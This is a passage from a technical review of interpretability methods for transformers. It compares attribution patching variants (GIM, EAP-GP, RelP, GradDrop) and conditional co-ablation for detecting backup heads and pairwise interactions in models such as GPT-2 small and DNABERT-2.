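For example, suppose an attention head has three positions with scores 0, 0 and −10 and values 1, 1 and 0, and each of two patches lowers a different one of the first two scores by 20. Either patch alone leaves the head's output at about 1, but both together reduce it to about 0, so the interaction is −1.00. The local cross term is −0.005 and the half-exact estimate is −0.0007. The first-order estimate of each single effect, −0.0002, is nearly right, but the derivatives miss the joint effect. Recomputing the softmax for one key at a time would miss it too.

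GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 in the backward pass before computing the softmax's derivatives. This spreads the attention out, so that positions with different values count for more. In the three-position example, the estimate for each patch grows in magnitude from −0.0002 to at most −0.03, which is still a small part of the joint effect. It also no longer estimates the effect of one patch alone, which is close to zero. Edin and colleagues say that the right target depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a patch changes all the interacting scores together.

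The study looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. It counted a case when at least two positions each had more than 1% of the attention and their values had nearly equal effects. Every input had such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately, and the modified gradient predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary one.

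It is less clear that the softmax change explains GIM's performance. GIM had the highest average on one of the two measures of the MIB circuit benchmark, 2.13 against 1.56 for EAP-IG. But it also halves gradients at products and treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn in a test that scores input words. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is higher when removing the top-scoring words changes the prediction more. Averaged over the six datasets and five models in their results, comprehensiveness was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the layer-normalisation change and 0.36 without the halving.

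### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG as a repair for edges that matter but have a near-zero gradient at the clean run. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path instead of relying on that one point. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that the straight path EAP-IG uses is itself a problem. For one edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and changed only in between.

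EAP-GP builds a path that depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradients at the points along the path and multiplies the average by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

The researchers compared circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges. The faithfulness score in the table is 100% when the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0% when it performs no better than the whole model does on corrupted inputs.

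| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on IOI is large, but it measures the quality of a circuit rather than the accuracy of any edge's estimated effect. EAP-GP also took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG with the same number of steps, and EAP-IG might have improved with the extra time.

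The explanation in terms of flat regions is also incomplete. Flat regions cause no error in an exact integral, because the output doesn't change there, but they use up sample points, which matters when there are only five. EAP-GP's score multiplies the average gradient along its path by the straight-line difference. This is not the integral of the gradient along that path, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the total effect. The published formula also gives every step a length of one. In the two-position example, five such steps would only reduce the gap from 10 to 5, and the estimate would be −0.04, compared with −0.86 from five gradients spread along the straight path. The code may scale the steps differently.

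### Changing the rules of the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps attribution patching's two forward passes and one backward pass but replaces the gradient with a substitute from layer-wise relevance propagation. This family of methods passes the output's score back through the network with a separate rule for each type of layer. For GeLU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the rule treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant. The slope is then the average slope between 0 and $x$ instead of the slope at $x$, so it gives the exact change in the neuron's output when a patch sets its input to zero. For layer normalisation, the rule treats the scale factor as a constant, as GIM does.

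The corresponding rule for attention would treat the attention weights as constants, which would avoid saturation but give every query and key a score of exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left this rule out and used ordinary gradients for the softmax. The table gives the correlation of each method with exact patching over 100 IOI prompt pairs.

| Model | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
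|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP's biggest gains are on MLP outputs. For attention outputs, it improved on attribution patching in seven of the eight models tested, usually by less, and was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. But in GPT-2 large, it rose from 0.461 to 0.965. Since RelP doesn't change how gradients pass through the softmax, most of the original error there probably came from GeLU and layer normalisation. Patching an attention output tests saturation only in later layers, though. The experiment didn't patch queries and keys, where a saturated softmax comes immediately after the patch.

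## What do derivatives miss when paths cancel or a backup takes over?

A component's slope can be close to zero even when nothing in the network is saturated. The residual stream carries a head's output directly to the logits, but later layers also read that output and change their own outputs in response. If those changes push the answer the other way, the slopes of the two routes can nearly cancel. Derivatives also miss backup components, which have little effect until a researcher patches another component.

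### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues split a component's effect into a *direct effect*, which reaches the output through the residual stream alone, and an *indirect effect*, which passes through later layers. Attribution patching estimates their sum. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A linear approximation that overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5% gives −0.9975 and an estimated total of 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

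For example, if a component $x$ adds directly to the output and a later layer subtracts $\tanh(x)$, the output is $y = x - \tanh(x)$. Patching $x$ from 0 to 2 has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −0.96, so the total effect is 1.04. At $x = 0$ the slopes of the two paths are 1 and −1, so the first-order estimate is 0. The second derivative of each path is also zero there, so the second-order estimate is 0.

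Adding higher-order terms doesn't help. The third-order estimate is 2.67 and the fifth-order estimate is −1.60, because the Taylor series of $\tanh$ diverges beyond a distance of $\pi/2$. Derivatives taken further along the patch work much better. The gradient at the midpoint gives 1.16, and the five-step second-order correction gives 1.03.

Cross terms can cancel in the same way. Suppose $x$ is the joint product of two components, so that $F(s,t) = 2st - \tanh(2st)$. Neither patch has any effect alone, but together they have an effect of 1.04, so the interaction is 1.04. The cross term at the unpatched run is 0, and so is the half-exact estimate, which patches one component fully and takes the slope for the other.

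### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues designed *GradDrop*, the part of AtP\* that deals with cancellation, to prevent opposing routes from hiding a component. It works as follows:

1. Run the original and contrasting prompts and save the activations, as in attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This has the same effect as holding the layer's output at its original value, so the slopes leave out every route through the layer.
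3. Multiply each component's slope by its patch direction to get an estimate without layer $\ell$.
4. Repeat for every layer, take the absolute value of each estimate, add them up and divide by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\nabla^{(\ell)}_{a_i} M\cdot\delta_i\right|$$

Here $\nabla^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient without layer $\ell$. The divisor is $L-1$ rather than $L$ because dropping a component's own layer always gives zero.

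In the $\tanh$ example, dropping the layer that computes $\tanh$ leaves only the direct route, which gives an estimate of 2. In a 12-layer network where no other layer responds to $x$, all other estimates are 0, so the score is $2/11$, or 0.18. This is far below the true effect of 1.04, but it raises the component's rank, and an exact patch can then measure the effect.

The method adds one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers, or 12 for GPT-2 small. Each added pass matches the ordinary one from the output down to the dropped layer, so reusing the shared part reduces the extra compute to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ passes, or 6.5 for GPT-2 small.

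GradDrop is unlikely to hide components that attribution patching already finds. In a model with $L$ layers, if only $k$ later layers affect a component's estimate, its GradDrop score is at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ of its attribution-patching score. With 12 layers and $k = 3$, this lower bound is 73%.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B with their Barcelona and Beijing prompts. GradDrop sharply raised the ranks of three important neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. This is strong evidence of cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

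The benefit was smaller on sets of many prompts. Paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another, so averaging over prompts already reveals many of the hidden components. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend recomputing the softmax for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

GradDrop drops whole layers, so it also misses a component whose effect passes through two heads in the same layer with opposite slopes. And it gives a high score to a component whose paths really do cancel. If a later layer subtracts an exact copy of $x$, patching $x$ changes nothing, but dropping that layer gives a large estimate.

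### When the reliability score detects cancellation

Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order correction by the size of the attribution-patching score, can also detect cancellation. The direct path is almost linear because its only nonlinearities are the final layer normalisation and the metric, whereas the later layers that produce the indirect effect are usually nonlinear. The slopes of the two paths can therefore cancel while most of the curvature remains, so the attribution-patching score shrinks faster than the correction and the ratio rises.

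The table applies this to $y = x - \tanh(x)$, with patches of length 2 from different starting points.

| Patch | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Exact effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.43 | 1.88 | 1.48 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 19.9 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 0/0 |

The score grows as the starting point approaches zero, where the slopes cancel exactly. At zero the curvature is also zero, so the ratio is undefined. Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity whenever the first-order estimate is exactly zero, so their procedure would flag this component. But the one-step correction it then makes is also zero, so the estimate would remain wrong.

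A component can score high without mattering. A slope of 0.0001 with a correction of 0.001 gives a score of 10, although both numbers are negligible. Zhang and Wang recommend absolute error bounds when the first-order estimate is near zero. The size of the correction is a simpler guide, because it is large only when the curvature predicts a large change.

### Cancellation in sums over prompts or components

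Paths that cancel are hard to detect because a backward pass returns only the sum of their gradients. Other cancellations are easier to avoid because they happen later, when a researcher adds up signed results that were available separately.

A component may have an effect of +2.0 on one prompt and −1.5 on another. These effects average 0.25, but their average size is 1.75. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancelled in this way across IOI prompts, so they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Their *cancellation ratio* is one minus the size of the summed effect divided by the sum of the sizes. It is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In this example it is 0.86.

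Averaging absolute values, however, finds components that matter on individual prompts, even if their average effect is near zero. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the size of its average effect, so by that definition some high estimates will be false positives.

Summing interactions over components, as a single global HVP does in each row, can hide them in the same way. Computing one HVP per component separates the partners, but each cross term adds together the routes that contribute to it, so the cross term in the $\tanh$ example would still be zero.

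### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Cancelling routes can also arise from *self-repair*, in which later components change their behaviour to make up for an ablated one. The standard example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and eight *backup name-movers* do more of this copying when the name-movers are ablated.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this by setting the outputs of the three name-movers to zero. The table shows how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference before and after.

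| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The groups don't add up to the logit difference because MLP layers and the token embedding also contribute. Ablating the name-movers removed a direct contribution of 2.52 but lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, so the direct effect was about nine times the total effect. The backup heads accounted for about half of the compensation. The other heads accounted for the rest, because their combined contribution had been lowering the logit difference and no longer did after the ablation.

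Ablating the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.30, far more than the 0.58 expected from the two separate drops. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of

$$-1.30 + 0.28 + 0.30 = -0.72.$$

Either group alone can therefore do most of the work, much like the two inputs of an OR circuit.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general training text. The repair generally didn't fully restore the head's original direct effect, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

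Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that partly compensate for removing a head. Removing the head changes the scale factor in the final layer normalisation, which rescales everything else in the stream. A small number of neurons also offset part of the lost effect, in what the paper calls anti-erasure. The rescaling is smooth and starts with the smallest change to the head, so a cross term can capture at least some of it.

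"Repair" may not be the right description. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the intact model. On IOI, seven heads had effects that varied with the size of the ablation as the paper predicted, and all seven were *counterweights*, which push against the name-movers' signal. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer and a counterweight responds with −0.4, so the output is 0.6. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0, which looks like repair even though nothing new has switched on.

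If the counterweight's response is proportional to the head's output, the interaction under overwriting is −0.4, and the local second-order cross term equals it exactly. A backup that switches on only after most of the first head's output has been removed would be much harder to detect from derivatives at the intact model.

### A backup with no slope

The function $y = \max(u, v)$ represents such a backup. Let $u = 1$ be the primary component, let $v = 0.9$ be its backup, and let the contrasting value of both be 0. The unpatched output is 1. Patching $u$ lowers it to 0.9, patching $v$ leaves it at 1, and patching both lowers it to 0. The interaction is therefore

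$$0 - 0.9 - 1 + 1 = -0.9.$$

At the unpatched run, a small change in $v$ has no effect on the output, so the attribution-patching score of $v$ and the cross term are both 0. The derivative for $u$ is also misleading, because it predicts a fall of 1 when the actual fall is 0.1. Adding the second-order term doesn't change this estimate, since the function is linear on either side of $u = v$.

Rerunning the gradient after patching $u$ solves the problem. The output now equals $v$, so the slope for $v$ is 1 and its score is −0.9. Subtracting its original score of 0 gives the exact interaction. The opposite order fails because the score of $u$ is −1 both before and after patching $v$, so the estimated interaction is 0. The half-exact method therefore has to patch the primary component and read the score of the backup. A researcher who doesn't know which is which can compare the two orders.

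Transformers are smooth, so their backups never have a slope of exactly zero. A smooth version of the maximum is $\frac1\beta\ln(e^{\beta u} + e^{\beta v})$, which approaches $\max(u,v)$ as $\beta$ grows. The table gives the estimates for the same patches, with the half-exact estimate taken after patching $u$.

| Function | Cross term | Half-exact estimate | Exact interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum, $\beta = 10$ | −1.77 | −0.66 | −0.80 |
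| Smooth maximum, $\beta = 100$ | −0.004 | −0.90 | −0.89 |
| Exact maximum | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The exact interaction hardly depends on $\beta$, but the cross term goes from twice the exact value to almost zero as $\beta$ changes. A cross term near zero is therefore weak evidence that two components don't interact.

### Can the intact model reveal a dormant backup?

Gong and colleagues prove that a score can't distinguish a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one if it is computed only from three measurements of the intact model: the head's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the head alone.

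The proof constructs a case in which all three are identical. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 after ablating them, and let $a$ and $n$ be the activations of a backup and an irrelevant head, both equal to 1. The output is

$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

With $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $a$ and $n$ are, so both heads have a slope of zero and an ablation effect of zero. They also have the same activation. When the primary components are ablated, the output equals $a$, so ablating the backup lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

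The argument doesn't extend to cross terms, because they describe pairs of components. The mixed derivative of this output is −1 with respect to $q$ and $a$, and 0 with respect to $q$ and $n$. The patch direction of both $q$ and $a$ is −1, so their cross term is also −1, which is the exact interaction. One HVP on the intact model would therefore distinguish the two heads.

But cross terms can miss a backup too. In the exact maximum, $v$ is less than $u$ at the unpatched run, so every derivative there that involves $v$ is zero, including mixed derivatives of any order. These derivatives therefore can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. Whether a cross term can detect a backup depends on how the backup switches on, and the proposition doesn't settle that.

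### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation* (CoAx), avoids derivatives. The researcher supplies a *primary set*, which is the set of components whose backups they want to find. The method then takes five steps:

1. Run the intact model and save the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
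4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. Score each candidate by the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This ignores an equal shift in all logits, which doesn't alter the predictions. The score uses the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require a metric such as the logit difference.

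A second proposition shows that the change in a candidate's effect after ablating the primary set equals the sum of all its interactions with members of that set. With three name-movers, this sum contains three interactions between pairs of heads, three among three heads and one among all four. The CoAx score compares only the sizes of the candidate's effects before and after the primary set is ablated, so it is not itself an interaction. If ablating a head raises a logit by 1 in the intact model and lowers it by 1 after that ablation, the interaction is large but the score is zero.

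The test used the three name-movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Each ranking was scored by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC for three ways to score a head, each used on the intact model, on the model without the name-movers, and as the difference between the two.

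| Score | Intact | Name-movers ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The best attribution score from the intact model was 0.665. GradDrop barely helped there because a mostly inactive backup has small gradients along every path. Scoring heads after ablating the name-movers worked better, but this ranking also includes heads that were already important. Subtracting each head's score in the intact model removes them.

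The difference between two attribution-patching scores is close to the half-exact estimate, except that a set of heads is patched instead of one. Scoring all 141 heads this way takes two forward and two backward passes per prompt, while CoAx takes 283 forward passes besides the clean run. The derivatives are therefore informative for this circuit, as long as the researcher takes them in both states.

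Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the sum of their exact pairwise interactions with the three name-movers, which gave an AUC of 0.927. Adding interactions among three or four heads raised the AUC only to 0.941, so pairwise interactions alone identify these backups almost as well.

Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, the top of the list can be unreliable even with an AUC of 0.941. Four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, and six of the eight known backups were in the top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20 and gave an AUC of 0.984, but the ratio is unstable for heads whose original effect is close to zero.

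### Controls

Ablating any three heads might damage the model enough to expose the backups. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the behaviour, size of effect on the output, and depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC fell to 0.40. A primary set made of other documented IOI heads gave an AUC of 0.69 or less.

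Layer normalisation explains a small part of the backups' response. When the researchers ablated the heads again with the scale factors fixed at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effect. The AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling also adds noise to the scores of the other heads.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating name-movers, which may favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to choose a second set of backups, looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the output. CoAx found these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

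The right measurements on the intact model can identify the backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their output size tracks that of the name-movers gave 0.93. The attention ranking requires knowing what the circuit does, and both rankings require more than a measure of each head's importance. The figure of 0.665 therefore reflects the limits of standard importance scores on the intact model.

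The researchers also tested whether the selected heads cause the repair. After ablating the name-movers, they held sets of eight heads at their original outputs so that those heads couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 for the known backups, 0.90 for the heads that CoAx selected and 0.27 for random heads. Holding fixed the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest in the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. Much of the compensation therefore comes from outside the documented backups, which fits the evidence for counterweights.

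Another experiment suggests that cross terms would work better on this circuit than on the maximum function. Instead of removing the name-movers entirely, Gong and colleagues reduced their outputs in steps. For each step, the table gives the average drop in the logit difference when one backup is ablated.

| Reduction in name-mover output | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from ablating one backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

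The backups' importance grew almost linearly from the first reduction, whereas in $\max(u,v)$, $v$ begins to matter only once $u$ falls below 0.9. If the growth is this steady, its initial rate predicts the full effect well, so a cross term computed at the unpatched run should detect it. The comparison doesn't include cross terms, so this is untested. An average over heads and prompts can also look smooth even if individual backups switch on suddenly at different points.

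### Results beyond IOI

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, each with three forms of prompt. In each of the 12 cases, they compared the CoAx scores with how much the behaviour degraded when they stopped each head from responding to the ablation. The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases, but it averaged only 0.12 and was 0.20 even for the name-movers.

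They also tested eight models of up to about 8 billion parameters on *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They ablated the four strongest induction heads in each model together with the ten heads that a method ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. Ablating the heads that CoAx chose did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models.

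However, CoAx had no clear advantage over scores from the intact model. Averaged over model families, the heads it selected did 6.7 times as much damage as random ones, compared with 6.9 for AtP\* on the intact model and 6.6 for attribution patching. Qwen2.5-7B raised these averages considerably, with a ratio above 22 for all three methods. Any important head scores well on this test, whether or not it is a backup, so the test can't show how well a method finds dormant backups.

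### Finding the first set of heads

The main limitation of CoAx is that it finds the backups of a known circuit but not the circuit itself, so the analyst must supply the primary set. The results also depend on that choice. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

A partial primary set can be enough, since the AUC was still 0.94 when the set contained only the name-mover with the largest ablation effect. This suggests that one could search without a known circuit by treating each head in turn as the primary set. The half-exact method already patches every head in turn. Gong and colleagues did not test such a search.

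Patching one head at a time would still miss a backup's own backup. Let $y = \max(u, v, w)$ with values 1, 0.9 and 0.85, and let each patch set its component to 0. Patching $u$ makes $v$ determine the output, but $w$ remains inactive. The exact interaction between $u$ and $w$ is 0, so even patching that pair exactly doesn't reveal $w$ as a backup. The half-exact estimate for $u$ and $v$ is −0.9, but the exact interaction is only −0.05, because $w$ takes over when both are patched.

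A researcher can find chains of backup heads by repeating the conditional step. Patching $u$ reveals $v$, and patching both reveals $w$. Each round needs one more gradient or one more exact scan of the remaining heads, and it depends on having added the right head in the previous round.

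## How do second-order estimates compare with exact pairwise patching?

Some researchers have patched pairs of components exactly and found interactions that are large relative to the single effects. Others have compared second-order estimates with exact patches, but only for one component at a time. The exact pairwise results still show what an estimator would have to get right, and one of them includes a rough test of whether a derivative at the unpatched run could have predicted the result.

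### Exact interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. To ablate a head, they replaced its output at every position with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. The values here follow the sign convention of $I_{ij}$, which is the opposite of theirs.

Most of their pairs involve the four *S-inhibition heads*, which make the name-movers attend less to the repeated name. Nine earlier heads (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) detect which name repeats and pass that information on. Two *negative name-movers* push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them raises the logit difference.

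All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head had a positive interaction, from +0.004 to +0.503. The S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier heads' outputs, so after one head in a pair is ablated, ablating the other removes less. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name-mover had a negative interaction, from −0.112 to −0.630. None of the 44 confidence intervals included zero.

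The S-inhibition head L8H6 had the strongest interactions. The table shows how ablating another head changes the logit difference, both in the intact model and with L8H6 already ablated.

| Head | Role | L8H6 intact | L8H6 ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | Induction | −1.082 | −0.579 | +0.503 |
| L6H9 | Induction | −0.443 | −0.148 | +0.295 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.451 | −0.199 | +0.252 |
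| L3H0 | Duplicate token | −0.544 | −0.377 | +0.167 |
| L10H7 | Negative name-mover | +1.249 | +0.619 | −0.630 |
| L11H10 | Negative name-mover | +0.828 | +0.408 | −0.420 |

Ablating L8H6 removed between 28% and 82% of the effect of each of the nine earlier heads, so these interactions are too large to treat as small corrections to the single effects. The interaction is positive where the earlier head's own effect was a drop and negative where it was a rise, so its sign has to be read together with the signs of the single effects.

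Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in a sum, which hides how large they are. The single effects of the circuit's 26 heads add up to −5.66, and ablating all 26 together changes the logit difference by −4.75. These totals differ by only 0.91, or 19% of the joint effect, but the absolute values of the 44 interactions above add up to 6.10. The positive interactions sum to +3.49 and the negative ones to −2.62, for a net of +0.87.

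Sets of heads also interact strongly. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone, and ablating the circuit alone had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. With the circuit ablated, these heads shifted the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the two sets is the difference between these two effects, +2.52.

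Exact pairwise patching can also miss backup behavior. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's interaction with the name-mover L9H9 alone and with all three name-movers ablated as a group. For the backup head L11H2, the interaction was −0.008 with L9H9, with a confidence interval that included zero, and −0.596 with the whole group. An exact double patch of L9H9 and L11H2 would correctly show almost no interaction, even though L11H2 changes from harming the task to helping it when all three name-movers are ablated. The difference must come from the other two name-movers or from interactions among three or more heads.

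The effect of ablating the negative name-mover L10H7 also changes sign. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 after the name-movers are ablated. This interaction, −1.52, is larger in magnitude than the effect of ablating any single head in the circuit.

These figures are averages. The widest confidence interval for an S-inhibition pair was ±0.032 over 1,000 prompt pairs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 between prompts, as large as the strongest positive interaction. An estimator could therefore get the average right and still be far off on individual prompts.

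### Two rows that matter only together

Measuring an interaction at two patch strengths shows whether the mixed derivative stays constant as the patches get stronger. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes this comparison in DNABERT-2, a transformer that predicts masked stretches of DNA. Each row of an MLP layer's last weight matrix sets one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Halving a row moves its entry halfway to zero at every position, and deleting the row sets the entry to zero, so each row is a component with its own patch fraction $t_i$.

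The researchers chose ten rows with unusually large activations and measured the model's loss on 256 DNA sequences. Deleting one row in layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and deleting another row in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Deleting both raised it by 2.0400. The interaction was therefore +2.0118, meaning that deleting both rows did more damage than the two separate deletions combined. The two single effects add up to 1.4% of the joint effect, so a researcher who shortlisted rows by their single effects could easily have dropped both.

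With both patches at half strength, the interaction was only +0.0528. Doubling both patches multiplied it by 38, whereas a constant mixed derivative would have multiplied it by four.

The half-strength runs are the corners of the quarter of the square nearest the unpatched run. By the averaging identity, the mixed derivative averages $0.0528/0.25 = 0.21$ over that quarter and 2.61 over the other three. If its value at the unpatched corner is close to that quarter's average, a local cross term would estimate the interaction at about a tenth of its true size. This is an inference from two points, since Tzanakakis and colleagues didn't compute the cross term. By contrast, the interaction of the name-mover and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small with their bypass grew almost linearly with the size of the patch.

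They also tested whether pairwise terms help to predict the effect of deleting larger sets of the ten rows. They compared four models:

- the sum of the measured single effects,
- the same sum multiplied by one fitted constant,
- an additive model with a fitted effect for each row,
- a pairwise model with fitted effects for the ten rows and all 45 pairs.

The experiment used 78 combinations of rows to fit the models, 20 to set the regularisation strength, and 20 to test the predictions. With the rows at half strength, the sum of single effects had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of −0.023, worse than always predicting the average. The fitted additive model had an $R^2$ of 0.517 and the pairwise model 0.888. With the rows deleted entirely, the additive model reached 0.581 and the pairwise model 0.790.

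The pairwise model had the lower mean absolute error in all 100 random splits of the combinations. Its largest pair coefficient was for the two layer-9 rows, although the fitting data didn't include the run that deleted only those two. The lower $R^2$ at full strength may partly reflect interactions among three or more rows, which the model can't represent.

This regression is a third way to estimate interactions, besides derivatives and double patches. It doesn't save compute on a system this small, because exact patching of every pair among ten rows takes 56 runs, while the regression used 118 combinations as well as the single deletions. Its advantage is that it is fitted to large joint ablations, so it doesn't depend on the curvature at the intact model.

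The same study found the opposite kind of interaction in a language model, SmolLM2-1.7B. In layer 7, deleting row 161 raised the loss by 287.2% and deleting row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but deleting both raised it by only 2.1%. Deleting row 749 therefore cancelled almost all the damage from deleting row 161. A bug that restores weights incorrectly could produce this result, so the researchers repeated all the measurements with a separate implementation and got the same values. They have no explanation for the mechanism, and they present each of these cases as evidence about a single model.

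Any screen based on single effects would exclude row 749, but its interaction with row 161 is as large as the whole effect of row 161.

### A bound for components in different layers

A theoretical upper bound on the size of interactions could let researchers skip many pairs without patching them. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tries to derive such a bound for pairs in different layers. The ablations edit weights to delete part of what a head or MLP layer writes. For edits in two layers, Khemais proves that the interaction equals the mixed derivative with respect to the two edit strengths, averaged over all combinations of partial edits. The same identity holds for patches.

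An edit in an earlier layer can interact with one in a later layer only if it changes the input that reaches the later layer. The argument therefore needs a limit on how much a small change can grow as it passes through each layer in between. For MLP layers, such a limit follows from the sizes of the weight matrices. Khemais derives the missing one for attention. Let $u_j$ be the normalised input at an earlier position $j$, and let $a$ be the head's output at the receiving position. Then

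$$\left\|\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}\right\| \le p_j\|W_V\| + p_j\,\|v_j-a\|\,\frac{\|W_K\|\,\|q\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector, $q$ is the query, $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $d$ is the dimension of the query. For a matrix, $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first term is the change in the value the head copies, and the second is the change in where it attends.

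Khemais checked the bound at 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by nudging the input in 24 random directions per site. The bound held every time, but it was 12 to 111 times larger than the biggest response, with a median of 71. A version that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times too large. The check is weak because the bound concerns the worst direction in a 1,536-dimensional space, which random directions mostly miss, so a moderately wrong bound could have passed.

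The bound can't yet predict an interaction, for several reasons:

- *It covers one layer and one position.* To relate two distant layers, a researcher would have to multiply the factors for all the layers between them, and the looseness would multiply too. A factor of 71 at each of three layers becomes about 360,000. Khemais did not test the chained version.
- *It limits first derivatives.* The interaction also depends on the curvature of the layers after the second edit, unless everything there is linear.
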